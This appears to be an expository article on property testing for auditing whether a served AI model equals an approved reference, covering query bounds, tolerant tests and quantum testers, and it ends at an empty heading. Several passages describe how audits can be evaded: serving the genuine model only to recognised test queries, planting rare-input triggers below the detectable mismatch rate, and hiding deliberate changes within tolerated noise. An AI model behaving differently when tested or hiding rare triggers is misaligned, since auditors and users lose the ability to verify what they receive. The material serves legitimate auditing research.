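# Testing whether a black box equals a reference function, and what such tests certify about AI models

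## What does it mean to test whether a black box equals a reference?

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how to decide from only a small part of a large object whether the object has some property or is far from having it. One of its simplest problems is testing equality with a reference. Someone has a function they trust and a second function they can only try out on inputs, and they want to know whether the two are the same. The problem also comes up when companies serve AI models over the internet and a customer or regulator wants to know which model is answering.

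Suppose an auditor keeps a copy of an approved model on their own computer, and a provider sells access to what it describes as that model. The auditor cannot inspect the provider's machines, but they can send the same input to both systems and compare the answers. The approved model is the *reference*, written g. The system behind the provider's interface is the *black box*, written f. A *query* is one input that the auditor sends to f, together with the answer f returns. The auditor does not have *white-box access*, which would also let them read f's weights (the numbers set by training) and follow its internal computation.

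Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies run those models for paying customers. In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) with Meta's weights. Eleven served a different distribution of answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms as statistically inconsistent with their references. Such a flag does not show that anyone cheated, because providers sometimes run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, and sometimes get a setting wrong.

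### The definitions, on eight inputs

Suppose the only possible inputs are the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and g returns the majority bit, which is 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The provider's f does the same except on 111, where it returns 0. The *deviation set* is the set of inputs on which f differs from g, so here it contains only 111. If someone put the deviation there on purpose, 111 is a *trigger*.

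How different f is from g depends on how often 111 turns up. The auditor draws inputs at random from some probability distribution D, the *test distribution*. The *mismatch rate* is the probability that f and g disagree on an input from a stated distribution:

mismatch rate = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], where x comes from D.

If all eight inputs are equally likely, the mismatch rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. If D puts half its weight on 111, the rate is 50%. If D never produces 111, the rate is zero, even though f has not changed. The mismatch rate under the *user distribution*, meaning the distribution of inputs that the system receives in real use, may differ from the rate under the auditor's distribution. The *worst-case distance* depends only on the input on which the two systems differ most, however rare that input is. For the toy f, this distance is as large as possible because the box returns the opposite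 bit on 111.

A black box is *ε-far* from the reference when its mismatch rate is at least ε. With ε = 1/4 and eight equally likely inputs, a black box is ε-far if it differs from the reference on two or more inputs. The toy f is therefore not ε-far from g.

A *tester* is a randomised procedure that queries f and then accepts or rejects. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998), gave the general definition, which allows any distribution D and any error probability δ below 1/2. For a single reference it comes down to two conditions:

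- if f equals g, the tester accepts with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if f is ε-far from g, the tester rejects with probability at least 1 − δ.

The error probability δ is usually set to 1/3. Montanaro and de Wolf (2018) point out in *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing* that any other constant below 1/2 would work, since repeating the test and taking the majority verdict reduces the error.

One tester for the toy problem draws four inputs at random, allowing repeats, queries f on each, and rejects if any answer differs from g's. If f differs from g on j of the eight inputs, each draw misses those inputs with probability 1 − j/8, so the test accepts with probability (1 − j/8)⁴.

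| Inputs on which f differs from g | Mismatch rate | Chance that the test accepts | Requirement when ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | accept with probability at least 2/3 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 59% | none |
| 2 | 25% | 32% | reject with probability at least 2/3 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 15% | reject with probability at least 2/3 |
| 4 | 50% | 6% | reject with probability at least 2/3 |

This tester never rejects a box that equals the reference, a property known as *one-sided error*. This is useful in a dispute because every rejection comes with an input on which the box and g give different answers, and anyone with a copy of g can check it.

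With only eight inputs, the auditor can query them all. But Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so there are more than 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Nobody can query them all, and f could differ from g on any input left out. Property testing gives up exactness so that it needs only a few queries. Montanaro and de Wolf's first example is deciding whether a long string of bits is all zeros or at least an ε share of the bits are ones. This is the same problem as comparing f and g if the string has one bit per input, with a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they disagree.

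### The promise gap

The table sets no requirement for a box that differs from g on a single input. Such a box passes the four-query test 59% of the time and fails it 41% of the time, and neither verdict counts as an error. Goldreich and colleagues write that a tester is "allowed arbitrary behavior" on objects that lack the property but come close to having it. The guarantee assumes that the box either equals g or is ε-far from it, so it doesn't cover boxes with a mismatch rate above zero but below ε. A smaller ε narrows this gap but requires more queries.

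Whether an auditor can accept the gap depends on the application. Goldreich's *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (2016) describes several settings in which the trade makes sense, including one where the cases in between do not arise. Crude substitution fits that setting fairly well, because a provider who swaps in a much smaller model for all its traffic will probably change the answers to a great many inputs.

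In another of Goldreich's settings, an object that nearly meets the requirement is almost as good as one that fully meets it, or is easy to repair. The 1998 paper gives the example of an engineering design represented as a graph. The tester may accept a flawed design, but then only a few connections need changing. An auditor who applies this argument to a model assumes that harm grows with the share of inputs affected. That seems right if the model writes slightly worse prose on one prompt in a thousand, but it is badly wrong if the model provides a working cyberattack on one prompt in a million. The mismatch rate measures how often the model deviates, not how much harm each deviation does. Someone who deliberately chooses the inputs on which the model deviates can also choose so few that the mismatch rate stays below the level the test is designed to detect.

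Goldreich also suggests using a quick test to screen objects before a slow, exact check. This is less useful to an auditor who can only send queries, because that auditor has no exact check to run afterward.

The gap can hurt honest providers too. Suppose a provider's hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, which harmlessly changes a few answers. The four-query test does not guarantee that this provider passes, and adding queries makes failure more likely. With twenty queries, the toy f fails 93% of the time. A *tolerant test* addresses this with two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. It must accept every box with a mismatch rate of at most ε₁ and reject every box with a rate of at least ε₂. A gap remains between the two thresholds. Goldreich warns that tolerant testing may be harder than standard testing, but it may be hard to avoid for AI models. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a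 method for catching substituted models, such audits are hard mainly because honest providers run the same model in many different ways.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When an auditor reports that a box "passed", a reader could take this to mean any of the following:

- f equals g on every input;
- the mismatch rate under the test distribution is below ε;
- this test found no difference.

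The auditor knows for certain that the test found no difference, but that result alone doesn't determine what f does on the inputs the auditor didn't try. Concluding that the mismatch rate is below ε requires an argument about probability. If f were ε-far from the reference, the four queries would have missed the difference at most 32% of the time.

The 32% bounds the chance that a far box passes, not the chance that a box that passed is far. To calculate the second chance, the auditor also has to know how common far boxes are. Suppose every box either equals g or differs from it on exactly two of the eight inputs. If one box in ten is far, a box that has passed has about a 3% chance of being far, but if nine in ten are far, that chance is 74%.

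Montanaro and de Wolf observe that any box a tester accepts with high probability must be ε-close to having the property, including any box in the gap. This is useful, but it depends on how often the tester would accept over many runs, which an auditor who has run the test once does not know.

Passing tests does not prove equality on every input either. If the test distribution never produces 111, the toy f will pass every test. To prove equality without querying every input, the auditor needs to know something about f beforehand, such as that it belongs to a restricted family of functions.

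### Where the idea comes from

The question of whether a black box equals a reference is older than property testing, the field that now studies it. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld were looking for ways to check a program without trusting it. Goldreich finds property testing already implicit in their work, which included a test of whether a function is linear. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan then isolated the general notion in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996), which focused on polynomials. Goldreich and colleagues made property testing a subject of its own, extending it to graphs, allowing any distribution over the inputs instead of only the uniform one, and borrowing much of the set-up from machine learning theory. They also distinguished it from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-testing, which compares a program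 with one fully specified function g, whereas property testing asks whether f is close to any member of a class of functions. An audit against a reference is the older, narrower problem, though it can also be described as testing for a property that exactly one function has.

### How an AI audit departs from the textbook

The textbook f is a function in the strict sense, so it always gives the same answer to the same input, no matter who asks or when. A language model behind a provider's interface may give different answers to the same input, including at different times or to different users.

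An AI model's answers are usually random because it picks each token partly by chance. The approved model would often give different answers if the auditor asked it the same thing twice, so comparing single answers would wrongly flag honest providers. Gao and colleagues therefore compare distributions of answers.

The auditor also has to choose which inputs to test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the auditor's goal as equality on prompts from a given distribution. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used sets of 25 short Wikipedia passages, in five languages, and asked the models to continue them. A pass on such a test concerns the continuation of Wikipedia passages. A customer who wants computer code sends different prompts, which is one reason Gao and colleagues built their method so that users could run it on their own prompts.

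A provider may also want to pass the test, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the concern that the provider could recognise oddly built test queries and have the genuine model answer those. The textbook definition doesn't cover this case, because the output of its f depends only on the input, not on whether an auditor or a customer sent it.

Finally, the box may change. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a regulator who measures how differently a company's model treats two groups of people. After the audit, the company can switch to any other model that agrees with the answers it has already given. In the paper's example, one group has 2n possible members, and the regulator gets an accurate estimate by querying n of them at random. The company then changes its decisions on the other n, which can move the gap between the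 groups by as much as one half. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies property testing to AI models, and requires that the test data come after the model's training and that nobody modify the model at any point in the process. The textbook guarantee also applies to a provider's model only if the model stays fixed, but audits do not always state this condition.

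### Equality is not safety

Even if none of these difficulties arose and the auditor knew that f equals g on every input, this would show only that f is exactly as safe as g. If the approved model g explains how to make a poison, the provider's model f does too, and it passes the audit. If the provider adds a filter that blocks such answers, its product becomes safer but fails the audit, because it no longer equals g.

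Safety needs a separate evaluation. Couteau and colleagues treat harmlessness as the average score that some rule gives to pairs of inputs and answers, which requires no reference model. Lintilhac's doctoral dissertation, *Property Testing AI* (2025), groups accuracy, fairness, robustness and privacy by the methods each requires.

An equality test can still extend a safety result from g to f. Suppose someone has measured how often g gives harmful answers on inputs from D. If the rule for what counts as harmful depends only on the input and the answer, f and g can be judged differently only on inputs where their answers differ. On inputs from D, the rate of harmful answers from f is therefore at most the rate from g plus the mismatch rate. This bound is weak when harm is rare. If g answers harmfully once in 10,000 inputs and the auditor has established a mismatch rate below 1%, the provider's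 model f could still answer harmfully on almost 1.01% of inputs, about a hundred times as often as g, the model the regulator approved.

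## How many classical queries are needed, and what does a pass certify?

About 300 classical queries are enough to tell a black box that equals its reference from one that differs on 1% of inputs, with a 5% risk of missing the difference. Each classical query sends one ordinary input and returns one answer. The number of queries needed does not depend on how many possible inputs there are. A quantum tester could query many inputs in superposition and, as Montanaro and de Wolf note, would need on the order of 1/√ε queries instead of 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which the black box and its reference differ.

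### The test, step by step

The auditor first chooses ε, the smallest mismatch rate that the test has to catch, and η, the acceptable chance of missing it. The procedure is the four-query test from the eight-input example, with the number of queries now set by ε and η:

1. Set k to ln(1/η)/ε, rounded up.
2. Draw an input x from the test distribution D, independently of earlier draws.
3. Query f on x and compute g(x). If the answers differ, reject and stop.
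4. Go back to step 2 until k answers have matched, then accept.

*Testing Boolean Functions Properties* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2021) gives this procedure for functions that output a single bit and for inputs drawn uniformly, but the procedure works without either restriction.

A box that equals g always passes. If f is ε-far from g, each draw misses the deviation set with probability at most 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so all k miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−εk), which is at most η when k ≥ ln(1/η)/ε.

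Suppose a box differs from the reference function on one input in a thousand, so ε = 0.001. For a 95% chance of detecting the difference, η is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 2.9957, so 2,996 queries suffice. For a 99% chance, η is 0.01 and ln 100 is about 4.6052, so 4,606 queries suffice. Solving (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ η directly gives exact minimums of 2,995 and 4,603, so the simpler formula overestimates by one query in the first case and three in the second.

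| Mismatch rate to detect | Queries for 2/3 detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 110 | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 0.01% | 10,987 | 29,958 | 46,052 |
| one in a million | 1,098,613 | 2,995,733 | 4,605,171 |

A test needs only 4.6 times as many queries to cut its chance of a miss from one in twenty to one in a million. The number rises much faster for rarer deviations, because detecting a mismatch rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many queries.

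The auditor stops at the first mismatch, so it uses all k queries only on boxes that pass. If f has mismatch rate μ, finding the first mismatch takes 1/μ queries on average, so a provider that swaps in a model that answers half of all inputs differently will usually fail within the first few queries.

The calculation relies on independent draws, and 3,000 prompts made by filling in 30 templates are not independent draws from everything people might ask. If the box deviates only on a kind of request that none of the templates covers, adding more prompts from the same templates will never reveal the deviation.

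### Could better-chosen queries do it for less?

This auditor picks inputs blindly. Choosing each query in light of the answers so far wouldn't reduce the number needed unless the auditor knew something about where the deviations lie, and the proof is short.

Suppose D is uniform over a very large number N of inputs, and let f be a box that differs from g exactly on a random set S containing a fraction ε of the inputs. Then f is ε-far from g, so a valid tester must reject it with probability at least 2/3.

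Now take any tester that makes at most q queries, and fix its coin flips in advance, so that each query depends only on the answers so far. As long as every answer matches g's, the tester sends exactly the queries that it would have sent to a box equal to g. Those queries form a fixed list of at most q inputs, and the list does not depend on S. Each input on the list lies in S with probability ε, so the chance that any of them does is at most qε. If none of them does, the tester reaches the same verdict on f as on g. Therefore

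Pr[reject f] ≤ Pr[reject g] + qε.

The left side must be at least 2/3, and the tester may reject g with probability at most 1/3, so q must be at least 1/(3ε), which is 334 queries for ε = 0.001. The test above achieves the same error probability with about 1.1/ε queries. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor, so the optimal number of queries is of order 1/ε, written Θ(1/ε). Xie and colleagues state the same lower bound, but their proof is less rigorous because it treats the tester's queries as if they were random. The proof here randomizes the deviation set instead, so it holds for every way of choosing queries.

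The same argument shows more precisely that, when N is huge, a fixed list of q inputs misses S with probability very close to (1 − ε)^q. A tester that never rejects an honest box therefore needs practically all of the 2,995 queries to reach 95% detection at ε = 0.001. If the tester may reject 5% of honest boxes, the minimum falls only to 2,943, and an auditor can reach it by rejecting one box in twenty at random before sending any queries.

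An experiment on language models shows the same effect. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted made-up 16-character secrets in copies of two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the copies to refuse to reveal them. For each secret they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight versions each of a role, a request, an output format and a form of pressure. They ran every prompt, so they knew exactly which ones leaked the secret. In 30 of 48 pairs of a secret and a model copy, the copy revealed the secret on at least one prompt.

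They then compared ways of picking 256 of the 4,096 prompts. Random picking is expected to miss every leaking prompt in 41% of the 30 pairs. An adaptive rule, which favoured the kinds of prompt that had already leaked, missed them all in about 43%. The adaptive rule typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, against 6% for random picking. But it could adapt only after finding a first leak, and that leak was already enough to detect the problem.

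An auditor with good guesses about where a model misbehaves can do better than random sampling on real systems. The lower bound applies to an auditor who must detect every ε-far box, including boxes built by someone who knows those guesses.

### What a clean run certifies

Suppose an auditor has sent 10,000 queries and every answer matched. A box with mismatch rate μ gives such a run with probability (1 − μ)^10,000. At μ = 0.0003 this is just under 5%, and it falls further as μ rises. The auditor can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the mismatch rate under the test distribution is at most about 0.0003. In general, if all k answers match, the upper bound at confidence level 1 − η is

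u = 1 − η^(1/k) ≤ ln(1/η)/k,

a formula that Feng and Stiller give for audits that find no leak. At 95% confidence it comes to roughly 3/k, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If auditors used it on many boxes and stated a bound only for those that passed, they would state a bound below the true mismatch rate in at most 5% of all their audits, whatever the true rates are.

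The 95% confidence level is not the probability that a box that passed is sound, because the box's deviation rate could still be anything below the bound of 0.0003. A box that deviates on one input in 10,000 passes 10,000 queries 37% of the time, and a box whose trigger turns up once in a million inputs passes 99% of the time. A perfect box always passes, so a pass should barely reduce anyone's prior suspicion of such a rare trigger.

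The number of queries an auditor needs also depends on how common bad boxes are. Suppose 1% of boxes are ε-far from the reference, the rest equal it, and the auditor wants at most one wrong verdict per thousand boxes. The auditor then needs to catch only 90% of the bad boxes, which takes about 2.3/ε queries. If instead 99% of boxes are bad, the same overall error rate requires catching 99.9% of them, which takes about 6.9/ε queries. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses essentially this example to show that the number of samples needed to tell two cases apart can depend on which of them is rare. If only a small share α of boxes equal the reference and the overall error must stay below α/10, the number of queries grows like log(1/α)/ε. If the bad boxes are the rare ones, it stays on the order of 1/ε.

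The auditor also has to fix k beforehand and report the result whatever it is. A box with a mismatch rate of 0.0003 passes a 10,000-query audit about 5% of the time. If its provider commissions twenty such audits, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Publishing only that one would mislead readers, even though every number in it would be correct.

Whether 0.0003 is low enough depends on how much the system is used. If a service answers ten million requests a day, and those requests follow the test distribution, a mismatch rate at this bound means 3,000 deviating answers a day.

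### The price of exact equality

With N equally likely inputs, a box that differs from the reference function on a single input has a mismatch rate of 1/N, the smallest possible rate above zero. A test that rules out even that box is a test of exact equality.

A deterministic tester has to query all N inputs to establish that the box equals the reference function. If it accepted after fewer queries, all of them matches, it would also wrongly accept a box that deviates only on an input it skipped, because that box would give the same answers to the same queries.

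Choosing the queries at random helps little. A random set of B different inputs includes the one deviating input with probability B/N, so the auditor has to query 95% of all inputs to catch it 95% of the time. For a secret that leaks on only one of Feng and Stiller's 4,096 prompts, that means 3,892 queries, and 256 queries would miss the leak 94% of the time. In their data, 13 of the 30 leaking pairs leaked on seven prompts or fewer, and these pairs accounted for most of the expected misses. If none of 256 randomly chosen prompts leaks, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak.

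An auditor who wants to cover most of a small set should also avoid repeats. If draws could repeat, as they can in the basic test, detecting a single leaking prompt with 95% probability would take about 12,270 draws, three times the number of prompts. In a domain as large as a language model's, repeats almost never happen, so avoiding them makes no difference.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ thirty-token prompts, each about the length of a long sentence. A machine that had made a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶. The chance that it had tried one particular prompt would be about 4 in 10¹²⁴.

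The basic test with ε = 0.001 needs only 2,996 queries on this same set of prompts. It needs so few because it is only designed to detect mismatch rates of at least 0.001. On 10¹⁵⁰ equally likely prompts, that rate means 10¹⁴⁷ deviating prompts, and the test carries no guarantee for a box with slightly fewer. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and a sensible test distribution would give them little weight. But sensible prompts are also far too numerous to check one by one, so the auditor can't establish exact equality without already knowing, for instance, that f belongs to a class of functions that never differ on just a few inputs.

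### When honest boxes disagree too

The basic test assumes that an honest box never disagrees with the reference, but rounding can change an honest provider's answers even when the model always picks the most likely token. Because computers round each result, adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on one large model gave 80 different outputs.

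*MarginGate* (2026) measured the effect of processing requests in batches and found that such changes are rare and tend to occur where two tokens are almost tied. But a single changed token can change the rest of an answer. Feng and Stiller ran their prompts on unmodified base models, first in batches of eight and then one at a time, and about a third of the answers differed (22,159 of 65,536). None of these differences changed whether an answer leaked a secret, so an auditor who checks only for leaks would not count them as mismatches, but one who compares whole answers would.

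Rejecting at the first mismatch does not work with this kind of noise. Such a test needs 149 queries to catch a 2% mismatch rate with 95% probability, but with that many queries it also rejects 78% of honest boxes if their mismatch rate is 1%. The auditor needs a tolerant test, with its two thresholds ε₁ and ε₂. *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2004) made this idea precise.

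Ron (2025) points out in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* that a standard tester whose q queries are each uniformly distributed already tolerates mismatch rates of order 1/q. This tolerance is small for the 149-query test, which passes an honest box at least 95% of the time only if the box's mismatch rate is below about 0.03%.

Tolerance can be very expensive for other properties. Ron describes properties of strings for which a standard tester's cost depends only on ε, while a tolerant tester's cost grows with the length of the string. Equality with a single reference is much easier, because the auditor can estimate the mismatch rate simply by counting. In k queries, a box at the lower rate gives about kε₁ mismatches and a box at the higher rate about kε₂, with a random scatter of about √(kε₂) or less around these averages. To tell the boxes apart, the auditor needs the gap k(ε₂ − ε₁) to be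 a few times larger than the scatter. Solving for k gives a cost of order

ε₂ / (ε₂ − ε₁)².

No test can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Kazemi and Jog (2026), in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, recall the two standard facts behind this limit. First, the number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart is of order 1/H², where H² is the Hellinger divergence, a measure of how much they differ. Second, for two coins that land heads with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, at least one of which is at most 1/2, H² is of order (ε₂ − ε₁)²/ε₂. The limit also holds when the auditor chooses queries adaptively, because if each input deviates independently with probability ε₁ or ε₂, every new query is an independent flip of the same coin, whichever input the auditor picks.

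With ε₁ = 1% and ε₂ = 2%, the formula gives 0.02/0.0001 = 200, times a constant that depends on the error probabilities. To judge both a 1% box and a 2% box correctly 95% of the time, the auditor can send about 1,570 queries and reject if 23 or more answers differ. On average, the 1% box gives about 16 mismatches and the 2% box about 31. Boxes with mismatch rates below 1% or above 2% are even easier to judge, so the same threshold works for "at most 1%" and "at least 2%". *Quantum Hamiltonian Certification* (2025), which is about checking quantum systems, uses a test of the same form.

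| Rate to accept (ε₁) | Rate to reject (ε₂) | ε₂/(ε₂ − ε₁)² | Queries for 95% accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50 | 149 |
| 1% | 2% | 200 | about 1,570 |
| 1.5% | 2% | 800 | about 7,400 |
| 1.9% | 2% | 20,000 | about 207,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2,000 | about 15,700 |

Tolerating 1% harmless noise thus means the 2% test needs about ten times as many queries, and the number rises steeply as the two rates get closer. The test also loses its one-sided error. Because honest boxes now produce mismatches too, a single mismatch is no longer proof in a dispute, and the auditor has to rely on the number of mismatches.

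Ron shows that a tolerant test that works for every pair of thresholds is essentially equivalent to an estimate of the distance. An auditor may therefore do better to publish the estimate than only a pass or fail, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. For example, 16 mismatches in 1,570 queries give an estimated mismatch rate of 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 1.7%.

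Karvonen and colleagues measured how far apart the two rates are for real models. The provider and the auditor chose tokens with the same random seed, which makes a model nearly a function again, and the auditor checked each token given the text before it. Honest set-ups differed in hardware, software, or how they split the work between chips. In faulty set-ups, the provider saved money by storing either the model's weights in 4 bits per number or its cache (the stored results for earlier tokens) in 8 bits.

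| Model | Honest set-ups: share of tokens that differ | 8-bit cache | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0–5% | 4% | 7% |

For the two smaller models, a tolerant test can separate the honest set-ups from the faulty ones. The formula gives 16 for the 4-bit weights (1% against 8%) and 75 for the 8-bit cache (1% against 3%), so the cache should be about five times harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues needed 100 to 500 tokens for the large deviations and typically 1,000 to 5,000 for the cache. Their score also measures how far each token was from being the right choice, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

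The largest model is harder to test because one honest set-up, which ran the model on a different software library, disagreed with the reference on 5% of tokens, more than the 4% for the faulty cache. More queries can't fix this if the auditor looks only at the mismatch rate, because any threshold that accepts the honest set-up also accepts the faulty cache. Karvonen and colleagues left the set-up with the different library out of their main pool of honest ones, and say that users must decide which differences count as acceptable noise. An auditor's choice of ε₁ is therefore partly a policy decision, and a provider with unusual but legitimate software has reason to contest it.

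Per-token rates also understate the noise in whole answers. If each token had an independent 1% chance of differing, 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one difference. Comparing short answers, or only the part that matters, keeps ε₁ low and reduces the number of queries the audit needs.

Providers could remove the noise at its source. According to *LLM-42* (2026), users increasingly ask for deterministic inference, where the same request always gives the same output. Its method recomputes tokens in a fixed order before releasing them. *MarginGate* rechecks only the steps where the leading tokens are nearly tied, which came to 19% of steps on Llama 3.1 8B. With noise near zero, the auditor could again reject at the first mismatch. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, exact agreement requires both sides to use the same hardware and software, and many providers use their own.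 Without a common set-up, the auditor has to tolerate some mismatches and therefore needs extra queries.

The tolerance also covers deliberate changes. If the auditor allows 1% for rounding errors, a provider with very stable hardware could deliberately change the answers to almost 1% of inputs and still pass at least 95% of the time, as the test requires.

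## Can quantum queries lower the cost?

Quantum queries reduce the number of queries needed to detect a mismatch rate of ε from order 1/ε to order 1/√ε. Detecting a mismatch rate of one in a million with 95% probability takes about 3 million classical queries but fewer than 6,000 quantum ones. This reduction requires a black box that accepts quantum inputs. Laboratories that build quantum devices have such boxes, but a company that serves a language model through a text interface does not provide one.

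### What a query in superposition does

A register of n ordinary bits holds one of N = 2ⁿ strings. A register of n quantum bits, or *qubits*, can hold a *superposition* of all N strings, which gives each string a number, possibly negative, called its amplitude. Measuring the register destroys the superposition and returns one string, with probability equal to the square of that string's amplitude.

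A quantum query runs f on such a register, so a single use of the box acts on all N amplitudes. For a function that returns one bit, Montanaro and de Wolf describe a convenient version, the phase query, which flips the sign of the amplitude of every string x with f(x) = 1.

This does not let anyone read the whole function at once. If a tester starts with equal amplitudes, makes a phase query and measures, every string is still equally likely, because squaring the amplitudes removes their signs. The tester learns nothing about f unless the amplitudes interfere before the measurement, so that some add up and others cancel.

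### An identity test, line by line

Xie and colleagues use interference to test whether two one-bit functions are equal. In the eight-input example, g returns the majority bit and f differs from it only on 111. Their test then works like this:

1. Set three qubits to 000 and apply a *Hadamard transform*, which spreads the amplitude evenly over all eight strings. Each string now has amplitude 1/√8, about 0.35.
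2. Make a phase query to f. It returns 1 on 011, 101 and 110, so those three amplitudes become negative.
3. Make a phase query to g, which returns 1 on the same three strings and on 111. The first three amplitudes flip back and that of 111 becomes negative. In general, string x now has the sign (−1)^(f(x)+g(x)), which is positive where f and g agree and negative where they differ.
4. Apply the Hadamard transform again. If f equals g, every sign is positive and the second transform undoes the first, so the register returns to 000. Otherwise the amplitude left on 000 is the average of the signs, which here is (7 − 1)/8 = 3/4.
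5. Amplify the amplitude that has moved to other strings, then measure. Accept if the result is 000 and reject if it is anything else.

For a mismatch rate μ, the average sign is 1 − 2μ, so without the amplification the test would reject with probability 1 − (1 − 2μ)² = 4μ(1 − μ). For the toy f this is 44%, while one random classical query detects the difference 12.5% of the time. When μ is small, the test's detection probability is only about four times the classical one, and the square-root improvement comes from the amplification.

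### Amplitude amplification

An arrow of length one can represent the register's state after step 4. The horizontal direction stands for the all-zeros string, and the vertical direction stands for all other strings together. The arrow points slightly above the horizontal, at an angle θ with sin²θ = 4μ(1 − μ).

Each amplification step reflects the arrow twice. The first reflection is in the horizontal axis, and the tester makes it by flipping the sign of every string except all zeros. The second is in the line along which the arrow originally pointed. For this one the tester runs steps 1 to 4 backwards, flips a sign, and runs them forwards again. Together the two reflections rotate the arrow by 2θ. After j steps it stands at the angle (2j + 1)θ, and a measurement detects the difference with probability

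sin²((2j + 1)θ).

While the angle is small, the vertical part of the arrow grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the probability of detection grows with the square of that number. With repeated classical queries, the probability grows only in proportion to their number. If f equals g, θ is zero and the arrow stays horizontal, so the test has one-sided error.

For a mismatch rate of 10⁻⁶, θ is about 0.002. The arrow is nearly vertical after 392 steps, and the test then misses the difference less than once in a million runs. Each step uses f twice, once backwards and once forwards, and the initial circuit uses it once, so the total is 785 queries to f. Xie and colleagues also count the queries to g, which doubles the total. An auditor who holds the reference can make those queries without anyone else's help, but needs to run g on a quantum computer.

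### When the mismatch rate is unknown

In their proof, Xie and colleagues use the true mismatch rate to choose the number of steps. A tester knows only that the rate is either zero or at least ε, and a number of steps chosen for ε can rotate the arrow too far if the true rate is higher. Suppose the tester fixes 392 steps to detect a rate of 10⁻⁶, but the box deviates on four inputs in a million, four times that rate. The arrow then turns twice as fast, passes the vertical and ends up almost horizontal again, so the test accepts the box in all but about three runs in a million.

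The usual remedy is to choose the number of steps at random and repeat the test. This works best in a simpler version, which uses Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm to look directly for an input on which f and g differ. The tester starts from equal amplitudes on all N strings, as in step 1. Each step then flips the sign of the disagreeing strings, using one query to f and one to g, and reflects the arrow in its starting line. After the last step, the tester measures the register to get one string x and checks classically whether f(x) differs from g(x). The starting angle is half as large as in the test of Xie and colleagues, but each step uses f only once, so for a known rate of 10⁻⁶ the search takes 785 steps and about as many queries to f.

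If the tester picks the number of steps for each run at random from 0 to 500, each run has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a disagreement whenever the mismatch rate is 10⁻⁶ or more. The chance that eleven runs all miss is then at most (3/4)¹¹, or about 4%. Passing all eleven takes about 2,760 queries on average and at most 5,511.

| Smallest mismatch rate to detect | Classical queries for 95% | Quantum queries to f, rate known | Average quantum queries to f for 95%, rate unknown |
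|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 7 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 25 | 94 |
| 0.01% | 29,958 | 79 | 286 |
| one in a million | 2,995,733 | 785 | 2,761 |

### A box that is wrong on every input

If f always returns the opposite bit from g, the mismatch rate is 100%, but every string has a negative sign after step 3. An overall sign has no physical effect, so the register returns to all zeros and the circuit always accepts. The circuit also rarely rejects when the mismatch rate μ is close to 100%, because the probability of rejection, 4μ(1 − μ), is then close to zero.

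Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the mismatch rate is at most 1/15, because larger rates are easy to handle classically. Indeed, 44 random classical queries detect any rate above 1/15 with 95% probability. But the printed algorithm doesn't include such a check, so anyone who implemented it exactly as written would approve a box that is wrong every time.

A direct search detects a difference even when f and g differ on every input, because any string the tester measures will then fail the final classical check. Like the classical test, the search also returns an input on which f and g differ. The circuit of Xie and colleagues instead returns a nonzero string that proves a difference exists but is not itself such an input.

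In another algorithm, Xie and colleagues deliberately treat equality and complete opposition as one case. The algorithm uses six queries to distinguish that case, without error, from a given intermediate correlation between f and g, whereas a deterministic classical algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to N. Most of this gap comes from requiring certainty. For the correlations they allow, the mismatch rate is between about 7% and 93%, so a classical tester can query 44 random inputs, look for a mixture of matches and mismatches, and be right 95% of the time.

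### Why no quantum test does much better

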